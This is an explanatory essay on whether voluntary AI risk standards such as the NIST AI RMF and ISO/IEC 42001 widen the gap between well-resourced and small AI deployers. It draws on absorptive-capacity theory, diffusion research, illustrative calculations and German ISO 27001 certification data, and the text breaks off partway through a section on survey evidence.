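# Do AI safety standards widen the gap between mature and immature deployers?

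## What AI safety standards ask of deployers, and what counts as a widening gap

AI safety standards describe how an organisation should identify, control and monitor the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Governments and standards bodies write them, and most are voluntary. Much of their content concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, as distinct from the developers who built it. A hospital with a chatbot for appointment requests is a deployer, and so is a shopkeeper who writes job adverts with ChatGPT.

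Voluntary guidance only helps organisations that adopt it, and adopting it takes staff, time and someone with the authority to change working practices. This raises the worry that careful organisations will use the guidance to become more careful while the rest do not improve.

Suppose a bank and a twelve-person lettings agency buy the same AI assistant to summarise customer files and draft replies, and both download the same free safety guidance. The bank has a model-risk team that tests its statistical and AI models and can hold one back. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of US national banks, has also given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which includes components on model risk, outside vendors and internal audit. Much of the guidance therefore describes work the bank's staff already do. At the agency, the office manager reads the guidance, but nobody there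 has ever tested software, so a tenant will probably be the first to notice if the assistant invents a clause in a tenancy agreement.

### The two AI standards

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is the best-known voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks and doing it. The functions contain 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long, each describing an outcome to reach.

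Here is one example task from each function. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems. For the lettings agency that might be a spreadsheet with three rows, but somebody has to find out which colleagues use which tools to fill it in. Under Map 3.5 the organisation defines how people will oversee the system, for instance who reads a drafted reply before it goes out. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring the system in everyday use, so the agency would have to check a sample of replies now and then, and recognise a bad one. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to switch off a system that behaves contrary to its purpose, and particular people need to know that this is their job.

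Twelve people could manage those four tasks but might not manage all seventy-two, and NIST does not expect everyone to. Users choose what suits their resources, and only some will, in NIST's words, "have the capacity to apply all categories and subcategories". This flexibility makes the framework usable by a small firm, but it also allows two organisations to report truthfully that they "use the AI RMF" while doing very different amounts of work, which makes survey answers hard to compare. NIST concedes in the same document that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones, and that the framework alone will not create the accountability or incentives that good risk management needs. NIST also had no evidence in 2023 that the framework works, and left evaluation of its effectiveness to future activities.

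NIST is revising the framework, according to an undated notice on the *AI Risk Management Framework* page of its resource centre. NIST had promised a formal review by 2028 at the latest. In July 2024 it added a companion profile for generative AI, which is listed on its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI RMF under its original name.

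ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, by contrast sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation runs its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the text unaltered as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clause 6.1.4, for example, requires the organisation to assess and record what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. For the lettings agency, that would include a tenant losing a home because the assistant got a notice period wrong.

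The standard applies to organisations of any size, and its definitions count even a sole trader as an organisation. The amount of paperwork may vary with size, and an organisation may leave out controls from the standard's annex if it justifies the omission. But it must keep evidence that the people whose work affects its AI are competent, and it must run internal audits at planned intervals with impartial auditors. If a firm's office manager chose its AI assistant, set it up and looks after it, the firm must find somebody else, perhaps from outside, to audit that work.

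The bank has an easier time because 42001 shares its clause numbers, clause titles and much of its wording with ISO's other management standards. A company already certified for information security has document control, audits and management reviews running, and can add AI to them. CEN, the European standards body, approved 42001 without changes in March 2026, and the foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gave CEN's members until September to make it a national standard. National status does not make a standard compulsory, and the duties in the EU AI Act are separate.

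### Why evidence from security comes in

Both AI standards are too young to have much of a record. Three older security schemes have one.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (NIST CSF), first published in 2014, is voluntary and sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST (2024) published a short guide to the current version for small businesses with modest security plans or none.

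ISO/IEC 27001, first published in 2005, is the international standard for managing information security. As with 42001, outside auditors can certify organisations against it. It mostly covers how an organisation decides what to protect and checks that it has protected it.

Cyber Essentials is the most basic of them. This UK government-backed certificate, launched in 2014, covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. According to the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, over 215,000 certificates have been issued, 49,248 of them in the latest twelve months. Certificates last a year, so the total counts many organisations several times, and the annual figure is a better guide to how many hold one now. Companies need a certificate to bid for government contracts that involve handling financial or personal data, so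 the scheme is not purely voluntary for all of them.

Researchers have had a decade or more to count the users of these schemes, survey them repeatedly and compare their losses. The schemes closely resemble the AI standards and often involve the same organisations. NIST first published its security guide for small businesses in 2009. The 2026 draft revision, Eliot, Marron and Thorn's *Small Business Cybersecurity*, narrows the audience to firms with no employees besides the owners, after commenters suggested a tighter focus than "small business".

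The analogy with security has limits. Security specialists broadly agree on a short list of basic measures, and an outsider can check whether a firm has installed its updates. For AI, NIST notes a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure risk. A firm that neglects security also usually suffers from the resulting breach, whereas a wrong answer from an AI system may harm only the tenant or the loan applicant. This gives laggards even less reason to act on AI guidance than on security guidance, so voluntary AI standards may achieve less than the security record suggests.

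### Maturity, size and skill

A mature organisation already has the staff, routines and authority to find and correct risks. Maturity models are attempts to measure this capacity. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) presents one with five levels, from "initial" to "optimized", and two separate scores out of 100. The organisational score averages answers to eight questions about processes, such as how the company identifies risks or buys AI from vendors. The operational score is the share of listed safeguards, such as red teaming or bias mitigation, that the company has put fully into operation. Separate scores are sensible because a company can have a good policy without any safeguards in operation.

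The operational score can make a company that recognises more risks look less mature, because respondents answered only about the risks they had picked out as relevant. A company that recognises one risk and deals with it completely scores 100, while a company that recognises eight and has finished half the safeguards scores 50.

Reuel and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations in early 2024 and left out companies with less than about $500 million in annual revenue. Any differences in maturity they found are therefore among large companies, and their results don't cover the lettings agency. Most other surveys report results by number of employees, because headcount is easy to ask about, and readers then take "small" to mean "immature". But a twelve-person software firm may have deep skill and no formal routines, and a retailer with 20,000 staff may have nobody who understands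 the AI it bought. "Small" is also a broad category, since Eliot and colleagues report that 81.9% of the 34.8 million small businesses in the US have no employees.

The remedies also depend on why a deployer lags. If laggards are held back by being small, because a compliance task costs the same for ten people as for ten thousand, money or simpler rules might help. If they lack skill, they need training or an adviser. If nobody has the authority to act, none of these remedies will do much.

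That last possibility has some tentative support. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had a language model play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the AI RMF to awkward cases. A language model also scored the 120 responses. The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own role, but more trouble connecting those tasks to someone with the power to make changes. The framework also fitted a conventional credit-scoring model better than an AI assistant for loan officers, where much of the risk lies in how people rely on the tool. No real organisation took part, so the exercise can suggest where adoption might stall but cannot show that it does. The paper usefully separates governance activity (policies, committees, documents) from governance that improves decisions, and both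 from a reduction in risk. A survey that asks "do you follow a framework?" mostly measures activity.

### Measuring a gap

Say that adoption of some safeguard rises from 50% to 70% among leaders and from 10% to 20% among laggards. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' adoption | 50% | 70% |
| Laggards' adoption (the floor) | 10% | 20% |
| Point gap (leaders minus laggards) | 40 points | 50 points |
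| Ratio gap (leaders divided by laggards) | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Adoption of the safeguard has risen from 50% to 70% among leaders and from 10% to 20% among laggards. The floor has risen and the gap has widened from 40 to 50 percentage points, but leaders have gone from 5 times as likely as laggards to have the safeguard to 3.5 times as likely. The ratio for organisations without the safeguard has moved the other way. Laggards were 1.8 times as likely as leaders to lack it (90% against 50%) and are now about 2.7 times as likely (80% against 30%). Many statistical studies report odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of adopting by the other's, and the odds ratio has barely moved, from 9.0 to 9.3. A study that reports only one of these measures could therefore show the gap widening, narrowing or barely changing.

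Which measure matters depends on who bears the risk. A tenant of the lettings agency cares about the floor, and gains nothing if the bank's practice falls to that level. The point gap matters more to a regulator deciding where to send help, since it shows how many more laggards in every hundred would have to adopt a safeguard to match the leaders. Ratios are useful for comparing safeguards with very different adoption rates, but they are unstable when the laggards' rate is close to zero, as it often is with a new standard.

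### What would show that a standard caused the widening

The gap between mature and immature deployers can widen for reasons unrelated to a standard. Mature deployers may have hired more engineers or come under pressure from their insurers. To show that the standard widened the gap, one has to compare the actual gap with the one that would have existed without the standard.

The invented figures end with a point gap of 50, but whether the standard widened the gap depends on what adoption would have been without the standard. If leaders would have reached 68% and laggards 12%, the gap would have been 56 points, so the standard narrowed it by 6, even though the observed gap widened. If leaders would have reached 55% and laggards 18%, the gap would have been 37 points, so the standard widened it by 13. The standard's effect on the point gap is its effect on leaders minus its effect on laggards,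 and neither effect is visible in the adoption figures.

New firms, many of them small, are starting to use AI all the time. If thousands start this year without safeguards, the share of small deployers with safeguards can fall even if no firm has become less careful.

Registers of certificates and one-off surveys can show only how large a gap is on a given date. Surveys repeated over time, with the same questions and comparable samples, show whether the gap grew, but not whether the standard caused the growth. Comparing adopters with non-adopters afterwards is biased by self-selection, because organisations that seek a certificate tend to have been careful already.

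A better test is a randomised experiment, in which researchers give guidance or help to organisations chosen by lottery, withhold it from others, and compare its effect on prepared organisations with its effect on unprepared ones. If there are equal numbers of prepared and unprepared organisations, detecting a difference between the two effects takes roughly four times as many organisations as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Policy changes can sometimes serve the same purpose as the lottery. When a law covers only firms above a certain size, or starts earlier in one region than in another, researchers can compare the firms it covers with those it does not yet cover, provided the two sets of firms were following similar trends beforehand.

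Voluntary guidance is hard to study in either way. NIST publishes the AI RMF free online for everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group of organisations without access to it. Researchers can vary the help around the guidance, such as a reminder, a plainer version or an hour with an adviser, but such an experiment measures the effect of the help rather than of the standard.

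## Theories of why prepared organisations gain more from guidance, and why they might not

Anyone can download the AI RMF, but the bank will probably get more out of it than the lettings agency. The usual explanation comes from research on industrial innovation. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked why some firms use outside knowledge, such as published science or a competitor's findings, better than others. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information, take it in and apply it, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

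The theory concerns innovation, where a firm profits from the knowledge it absorbs. Safer use of AI mostly benefits a deployer's customers, so the theory is better at predicting which deployers could use AI guidance than which will want to.

### Why prior knowledge matters

People learn new ideas by linking them to ideas they already have, so the more they know about a subject, the faster they learn more of it. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who didn't, partly because they understood programming concepts better. A brief introduction doesn't give this advantage, because people need long practice on related problems before a skill carries over.

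The same is true of the AI RMF's advice to monitor a system in everyday use. A model tester at the bank would think of sample sizes, error logs and when to switch the system off. The agency's office manager would understand the advice but not know how many replies to check or how many mistakes are too many.

An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. Many firms rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but those colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. It also helps if people know who can deal with which problem. A risk officer at the bank can forward a paragraph on monitoring to the right tester, while the agency's office manager has nobody to forward it to. A large retailer might do no better than the agency if it has only one AI expert.

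Firms cannot easily buy this capacity either, in Cohen and Levinthal's view, because much of the knowledge they need is about themselves. A consultant could write the agency a sound AI policy without learning that whoever covers the front desk on Fridays sends the drafted replies without reading them. But this argument is about new products and manufacturing processes. A simple safety control, such as having a second person read each letter, requires much less inside knowledge, so outside help may work better for safety than for innovation.

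Expertise can also be a hindrance. When everyone in a team shares the same training and vocabulary, they communicate well but may dismiss outside ideas. For example, the bank's model-risk team could treat an AI assistant as one more credit-scoring model and miss the risk that staff trust its drafts too readily. Prior knowledge helps most when some of it is close to the new subject and some of it is varied.

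### How a firm fails to notice what it is missing

Having some absorptive capacity makes it easier for a firm to build more, and helps it judge which new developments will matter. Cohen and Levinthal argue that these two effects can lead, in the extreme, to what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again use new knowledge from that field, however valuable the knowledge becomes.

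A firm falls behind in two steps. First, it no longer understands the signals that would change its mind, so it goes on believing the field has little to offer. Then, even if someone notices an opportunity, catching up has become more expensive than keeping up would have been, so the investment looks poor. This can happen without anyone being foolish. A firm, they write, "needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately".

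Firms with a lot of expertise also pursue what the technology makes possible, whereas those with little wait until something goes wrong, such as a fall in profits, and then look for a remedy. Waiting is especially unreliable for safety problems. The agency will review its AI assistant after a tenant complains, but a tenant who loses a deposit because of a wrong answer may never learn that the answer was wrong, and so never complain.

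Cohen and Levinthal add that the two kinds of firm can coexist for long only where competition is mild. In semiconductors, firms that did not pursue new technology aggressively seemed not to survive. But lettings agencies rarely go out of business over careless use of AI, so the laggards among them can persist for years.

A change of technology can also erase the leaders' advantage. When calculators went from electromechanical to electronic, some established makers left the industry because their expertise was in the older technology. Mature AI deployers could lose their advantage in a similar way if their routines were built for statistical models that produce a score and the systems they now buy write letters and take actions. The bank would keep its audit function and its authority to stop a project, but its testers would have much to relearn.

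### The model in symbols

Cohen and Levinthal had set out a formal version in 1989. For a single firm, with its competitors added together, it reads:

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*)

Here *z* is the new technical knowledge the firm gains, and *M* is its own research and development (R&D). *R* is the R&D of all its competitors, and *θ* (between 0 and 1) is the share of it that leaks out. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity, *γ*, is also between 0 and 1. It rises with the firm's own R&D and falls as the outside knowledge gets harder to learn. The firm's R&D therefore adds to its knowledge both through its own discoveries and by helping it learn from others.

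NIST's guidance would be part of *T*, the model's term for public knowledge. In an invented example, two firms each have 100 units of outside knowledge available (*θR* + *T*). The first does 10 units of R&D and has an absorptive capacity of 0.6, so it gains 10 + 60 = 70. The second does 1 unit and has a capacity of 0.1, so it gains 1 + 10 = 11. If the government publishes another 20 units, the first firm gains 12 more and the second gains 2 more. In this model, any addition to public knowledge widens the absolute gap between them.

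That result depends on giving both firms the same 100 units, with no term in the equation for how many of them a firm already knows. Leaving this out is reasonable for frontier research, where the findings are new to everybody, but much less so for safety guidance that largely describes what mature organisations already do.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object to another assumption in Cohen and Levinthal's model, that the harder outside knowledge is to learn, the more an extra unit of the firm's own R&D adds to its absorptive capacity. This is plausible for moderately hard material but cannot hold at every level of difficulty, since no amount of preparation helps with something impossible to learn. In Leahy and Neary's version, preparation helps only when absorption is neither effortless nor impossible.

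One formula they discuss, from the economists Morton Kamien and Israel Zang, makes the usable part of outside knowledge equal to (1 − *δ*) × *x*^*δ* × *X*^(1 − *δ*). *X* is the outside knowledge, *x* is the firm's own R&D and *δ* is the difficulty. Setting *X* at 1, a leader's *x* at 1 and a laggard's at 0.1 gives these illustrative results:

| Difficulty | Leader can use | Laggard can use | Point gap | Ratio gap |
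|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (easy) | 90% | 71% | 19 points | 1.3 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 3.2 |
| 0.9 (very hard) | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 7.9 |

The point gap is widest when guidance is moderately difficult. Guidance so technical that the bank struggles with it leaves both organisations roughly where they were. Rewriting it so that the bank can follow it but the agency can't would help the agency a little and widen the point gap a lot. Only further simplification would narrow the gap again. The exact numbers depend on a formula built for competitors' research, but the pattern of widening and then narrowing follows from Leahy and Neary's general argument.

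### What the tests measured

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe learning directly, so they tested an implication of their theory. If firms do R&D partly to learn, useful outside knowledge should prompt more R&D when it is hard to absorb than when it is easy. They combined a survey of R&D managers with US government records on 1,719 business units of 318 manufacturing firms for 1975 to 1977. They assumed that basic science is harder to use than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs.

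The results mostly fitted their predictions. In one of their three estimation methods, R&D as a percentage of sales rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry (a coefficient of 0.189) and fell slightly with the relevance of applied science (−0.080). The difference between the two was statistically significant in all three methods. As they had predicted, knowledge from universities was associated with the most R&D, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more R&D when more of the industry's knowledge leaked out, although economists had traditionally expected leaks to discourage it.

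This is decent evidence that firms invest in order to learn, but it doesn't show whether the firms that invested learned more or whether a gap between firms grew. The test also concerns only how much R&D firms did, and most deployers do none.

Later researchers often still used R&D to measure absorptive capacity. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, describe one study that used R&D divided by sales and another that counted the research communities a biotechnology firm took part in. They also report a study of computer modem makers, an industry that suits the R&D measure, in which new-product performance improved with R&D intensity up to a point and then got worse, so more preparation was not always better.

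R&D spending fails as a measure of deployers' ability to learn from outside knowledge. The lettings agency scores zero, and so would one run by a former software tester. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants (2022)* found that established firms doing no R&D still gained from outside knowledge, both from their own industry and from others, while those that did R&D gained only from their own industry. R&D spending therefore did not reflect whatever enabled the first group to learn.

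The source of the knowledge also seems to matter. According to Audretsch et al., in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover*, firms need substantial capabilities of their own to use knowledge from other industries, but can benefit from nearby firms in the same industry with very little R&D. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about established firms that do no R&D, so the point is unsettled. If the pattern holds for safety, advice from a lettings trade body would be easier for the agency to use than a framework NIST wrote for every sector.

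*R&D/Returns Causality* raises a harder objection. Tests of absorptive capacity typically multiply a firm's own R&D by its rivals' R&D and find that the product predicts returns. But if a firm does half of all the research in its industry while each rival does 5%, it is hard to see what the leader could be learning from them. Some firms may simply be better at research, so they spend more on it and earn more from it, and learning from others may have little to do with the pattern. Judging AI standards involves the same kind of self-selection problem.

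The management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into potential capacity, which covers acquiring and assimilating knowledge, and realised capacity, which covers transforming and exploiting it. An office manager who attends a good webinar on AI risk gains potential capacity, but if the owner then refuses to let anybody slow down the replies to tenants, the agency realises none of it. Training improves only potential capacity, so a survey of whether firms know about a standard could show laggards catching up while their practice stays the same.

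In 2006, Peter Lane, Balaji Koka and Seemantini Pathak criticised researchers for using absorptive capacity as a label, often equating it with R&D and seldom examining what it consisted of. In *The Configuration of Internal and External Practiced Routines of Absorptive Capacity*, Lewin, Massini and Peeters count more than 1,500 publications citing the idea in the fifteen years after its introduction, but still call the routines behind it a "black box".

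This looseness can lead to circular reasoning. If we infer that the agency has low absorptive capacity because it didn't use the guidance, we cannot then use low capacity to explain why it didn't. Costa (2026) comes close to this in *The Deployment Wall*. He argues that because nearly every company can now buy the same AI models, differences in their results must come from differences in absorptive capacity, but they could also come from money, customers or the kind of work. Costa, who works for an IT services company, presents the paper as conceptual rather than empirical. To avoid the circle, a researcher has to measure preparedness before the guidance arrives, for example by asking whether anyone on the staff has tested software and whether that person can stop a project.

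### When the guidance is old news to the leaders

Cohen and Levinthal's equation omits how much of the outside knowledge an organisation already has. A simple rule puts it back, using invented figures and no published model:

gain = absorptive capacity × the part of the guidance that is new to the organisation

Suppose a guidance document contains 100 pieces of useful advice. The bank already follows 70 of them, so 30 are new to it, while all 100 are new to the agency.

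| | Absorptive capacity | New units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| Agency, original guidance | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Agency, simpler guidance | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

With the original guidance, the bank goes from 70 to 94 and the agency from 0 to 20, so the gap grows from 70 units to 74. If a plainer version raises the agency's capacity to 0.5, the agency reaches 50 and the gap shrinks to 44. The agency is better off than before in both cases. Controlled experiments can test whether simplifying guidance has this sort of effect on capacity.

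The point gap widens whenever capacity multiplied by new units is larger for the mature organisation than for the immature one. Here the bank has 4 times the agency's capacity, and the agency has 3.3 times as many new units, so the gap widens slightly. The agency would have kept pace with a capacity of 0.24. Basic guidance should therefore narrow the gap, because the bank already follows nearly all of it, while guidance on advanced testing that is new to both should widen it.

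The result also changes over time. If the document stays the same and both organisations go back to it a year later, the bank gains about 5 of its remaining 6 units and the agency gains 16 of its remaining 80. The gap falls to 63 and keeps falling. If the document keeps growing, the gap never closes. With 10 new units of advice every year and the same capacities, the bank settles at 2.5 units behind the latest advice and the agency at 40 behind. Doubling the pace of new advice doubles both figures. AI guidance changes faster than advice on passwords, which is a reason to expect a larger permanent gap in AI than in security.

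All of this assumes that the agency reads the guidance, but it may not because of lockout. If 90% of organisations like the bank read it and 10% of those like the agency do, the average gain is 21.6 units for the first group and, even with the simpler version, 5 for the second. The simpler version helps the few laggards who read it a lot, but the average gap still widens by more than 16 units. Improving either the writing or the reach of guidance is worth little if the other remains a problem.

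### Catching up from behind

Economists who study growth have long had reason to expect laggards to gain more. A country with outdated technology can copy what others have invented, so each improvement takes it further. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) sets out a simple model in which a country can raise its productivity by innovating, which multiplies what it has, or by imitating, which closes some fraction of its distance to the most productive country.

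The imitation part has the same form as the rule for guidance. Absorptive capacity is replaced by the fraction of its distance to the frontier that a country closes each year, and the new material is replaced by that distance. If the frontier is at 100 and every country closes a tenth of its distance each year, a country at 80 gains 2 from imitation and one at 40 gains 6, so the country at 40 catches up. The gap can widen if the fraction shrinks with distance. If the country at 40 closes only 3% of its distance, it gains 1.8 and falls further behind the country at 80.

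The fraction may shrink as a country falls further behind, because it may need more skilled workers to catch up and find it harder to borrow. Skilled people also leave. In research on US states that Aghion and Jaravel describe, the migration of skilled workers to more advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the total effect of education spending on growth. Something similar could happen among deployers if the one person at the agency who is good at checking AI systems takes a job at the bank.

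Evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), whom Leahy and Neary cite in support of absorptive capacity, studied industries across thirteen OECD countries and found that R&D helped them adopt technology from abroad as well as innovate. An industry that was behind therefore had technology to catch up with, and its own R&D affected how quickly it did so. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, review later work on countries and find that the benefits of foreign R&D are generally positive but uneven, and that factors such as education and a country's own R&D help.

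Studies of individual firms conflict more clearly. Leahy and Neary also cite research in which local firms learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest, which supports the view that prepared firms gain more. Yet *On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI (2023)* found that the more productive a firm was, the less it learned from its peers, which suggests that weaker firms can catch up. Both findings could be right, since firms with a small gap may understand their neighbours best, while the most productive firms have little left to learn. If so, firms in the middle gain most and those furthest behind may gain least, and a study that compares only "large" with "small" firms would miss this pattern.

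None of these studies is about safety practice, where organisations face less pressure to catch up. Less productive firms lose customers to better ones and can see it happening. But the agency can't see how well the bank checks its AI drafts, and neither can the agency's tenants.

Aghion and Jaravel draw two conclusions that bear on guidance. The first is that more outside knowledge may not give organisations with very little absorptive capacity more incentive to build it, so publishing further frameworks would not by itself persuade the agency to train somebody. The second is that leaders and laggards benefit from different things. In the research on US states, spending on research education did more for growth in states near the productivity frontier, while spending on two-year colleges did more in states further from it. A single AI standard meant for both the bank and the agency probably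 suits one of them better.

### Costs, pressure and who hears first

Size alone can produce a gap, even between equally skilled organisations. Suppose that keeping an AI inventory, running an internal audit and preparing for an outside auditor takes 15 working days a year whatever the size of the firm. That is more than a day per employee for the twelve-person agency, but about six minutes per employee for a firm of 1,200. In practice the work increases somewhat with size, because larger firms use more systems, but it need not increase in proportion. Some of it also has to be repeated, as with a Cyber Essentials certificate, which lasts only a year.

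Looking at organisations whose size and skill don't match can distinguish this account from absorptive capacity. The cost account predicts that a small software firm with excellent testers would skip a certificate and a large retailer with little AI expertise would get one. Absorptive capacity predicts that the software firm would learn more from the standard. Both could happen, because getting a certificate and learning from a standard are different things. Data that count certificates, such as the German figures on ISO/IEC 27001, therefore don't show how much organisations learned.

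Costa concedes that very small organisations with simple data and few compliance duties may also face far less friction in putting AI to use. The agency has perhaps three AI tools, and much of the AI RMF would be irrelevant to it. Small firms may lack a way to find out which few pages apply to them.

A different account puts less weight on the organisation's own calculations. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field come to resemble each other because laws and powerful partners compel them, uncertain managers copy successful peers, and professionals carry the same norms from job to job. On this view, the agency adopts an AI policy when its biggest landlord demands one, whatever its skills. Adoption would follow contracts and regulation, so a less skilled firm with demanding customers could adopt a policy before a more skilled firm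 without them.

Pressure of this kind can close a gap quickly on paper, but it also encourages symbolic adoption, because the landlord wants to see a document and cannot check whether anyone reads the drafted replies. Certificate counts would then overstate how much the least prepared organisations have improved, especially among those that adopted the standard under pressure rather than for their own use.

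Everett Rogers, the sociologist who popularised the term "early adopter", described how new practices spread through social contacts. Costa summarises Rogers's five stages as knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation, and says most failures come in the last two. Rogers thought new ideas often widen existing inequalities, because people with more money and education tend to hear of them first and have more to invest, and advisers tend to spend their time on whoever is most receptive.

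If a practice eventually diffuses to nearly everyone, the gap between organisations widens while early adopters take it up and narrows as the rest follow. A wide gap three years after the AI RMF appeared could therefore be either a temporary lag or a permanent divide. For the gap to close, the practice must also stay stable long enough for late adopters to catch up.

Public health has the most direct experience of advice that helps the better-off more. A 2013 overview of systematic reviews by Theo Lorenc and colleagues found some evidence that media campaigns increased health inequalities between richer and poorer groups, while higher tobacco prices, the provision of resources and structural changes to workplaces reduced them. A campaign helps only people who notice it, believe it and have the time and money to act, whereas a higher price reaches every smoker who buys cigarettes. The overview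 also found some evidence that workplace smoking bans increased inequality. A ban doesn't depend on people reading advice, but it reaches only those whose workplaces have one and enforce it.

Voluntary AI guidance is closer to the media campaign, but harder to act on. Unlike a smoker, who can decide alone to quit, an organisation needs the agreement of whoever would lose by the change. At the lettings agency, that may be the owner who bought the assistant to save time.

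## Who adopts voluntary security frameworks: company registers and one-off surveys

If prepared organisations gain more from guidance, they should also be the most likely to adopt it. ISO/IEC 27001 has existed long enough to test this. ISO publishes a yearly count of valid certificates, but the count doesn't record the size, age or skills of the firms that hold them, and it can include a firm with several branches more than once. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind, 2021) instead used company websites to find out who the adopters were.

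### German firms with a certificate

The study drew its firms from the Mannheim Enterprise Panel, a database of Germany's active firms. In early 2019 the panel listed about 2.5 million firms and had web addresses for 1.16 million of them. A program tried to download up to 25 pages from each site and succeeded for 912,850 firms. It then searched the text for the standard's name in its various spellings and found it on 2,664 sites. Three people read those sites to see why each firm mentioned the standard, and another person checked every firm they had marked as certified.

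Only 792 firms (29.7%) held a certificate themselves. About as many (29.8%) pointed to a certified partner, such as a data centre, which the researchers call indirect certification. About a quarter sold consulting on the standard. Another 6.7% employed IT staff with personal certificates, and 5.4% followed the standard without a certificate.

| | Certified, all sectors | Other firms, all sectors | Certified, IT services | Other firms, IT services |
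|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average employees | 76 | under a third of that | 61 | 15 |
| Average age in years | 17 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| Average innovation score | 57% | about half that | 62% | almost 50% |

The innovation score is the estimated probability that a firm has recently released a new product. A neural network produced it from the text of the firm's website, after training on the websites of firms that had answered a national innovation survey.

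The certified firms are larger than the rest but also younger, which is unusual because larger firms tend to be older. Sector explains part of this, since IT service companies made up 43% of certified firms but only about 4% of all firms. Consultancies, financial firms and utilities were also overrepresented, while few certified firms were in construction, retail or manufacturing.

These shares imply that just under 1% of the IT service firms held a certificate, against roughly 0.05% of the others. IT service firms were therefore about 18 times as likely to hold one, but the difference was less than one percentage point. With so few firms certified, certification cannot have changed the average German firm much, whatever it does for the firms that have it.

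Averages can't separate the effects of size, age and trade, so Mirtsch and colleagues fitted a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(certified) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁ × size + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × innovation + sector)

The sum in brackets is a score for each firm, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights (*b*₁, *b*₂ and so on) are the values that best reproduce which firms had certificates. They are estimated together, so the weight on innovation reflects differences between firms of similar size, age and sector.

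The effect of a weight depends on the firm's starting chance of having a certificate. Adding 0.2 to the score raises a 50% chance to 58%, but a 0.1% chance only to about 0.2%. Nearly all German firms start near 0.1%, so a trait can double a firm's chance and still lead to very few certificates.

Larger firms, more innovative firms and IT service firms were more likely to hold a certificate, and older firms were less likely. Among IT service firms alone, size and innovation still predicted certification, but age did not. Fewer than one firm in a thousand was certified, and such models can misjudge rare outcomes, but a correction for rare events gave the same pattern.

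This is reasonable evidence that prior knowledge matters separately from size. It would be stronger if the innovation score came from a source other than the firms' websites. A firm with a detailed technical website is more likely to mention its certificate on a page the program read, and perhaps also more likely to get a high innovation score from the neural network.

The search also missed many firms. Mirtsch and colleagues checked it against the public register of one auditor, TÜV Rheinland, which listed 261 certified German firms. The sector mix was similar, apart from more utilities in the register. The search would have found only 44% of the registered firms that were in its database, partly because large firms tend to mention their certificates deep inside their sites. The true average size of certified firms is therefore probably above 76.

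The comparison group has gaps too. More than half of the firms in the database had no listed web address, and the program covered few firms that were both very small and very young. Adding more of these firms would make the uncertified firms look even smaller and lower their average age, so some of the seven-year age difference may come from their absence.

An ISO/IEC 42001 register would probably have a similar bias towards firms that already hold certificates. Of the 792 certified firms, 44% also held at least one ISO certificate for quality, environmental or energy management. The register might be even less informative about deployers, because many of the certified firms in Germany sell IT to others. The number of AI certificates could rise quickly even if the lettings agency and most of the shops, builders and factories that use AI had none.

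### Why some firms certify and others don't

The sector result may arise because IT firms find the standard easier to understand, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts, or because their customers insist on it. Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021), in *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies*, telephoned 806 certified German firms in early 2020 and received 125 usable answers to an online questionnaire, 73 from IT companies and 52 from others.

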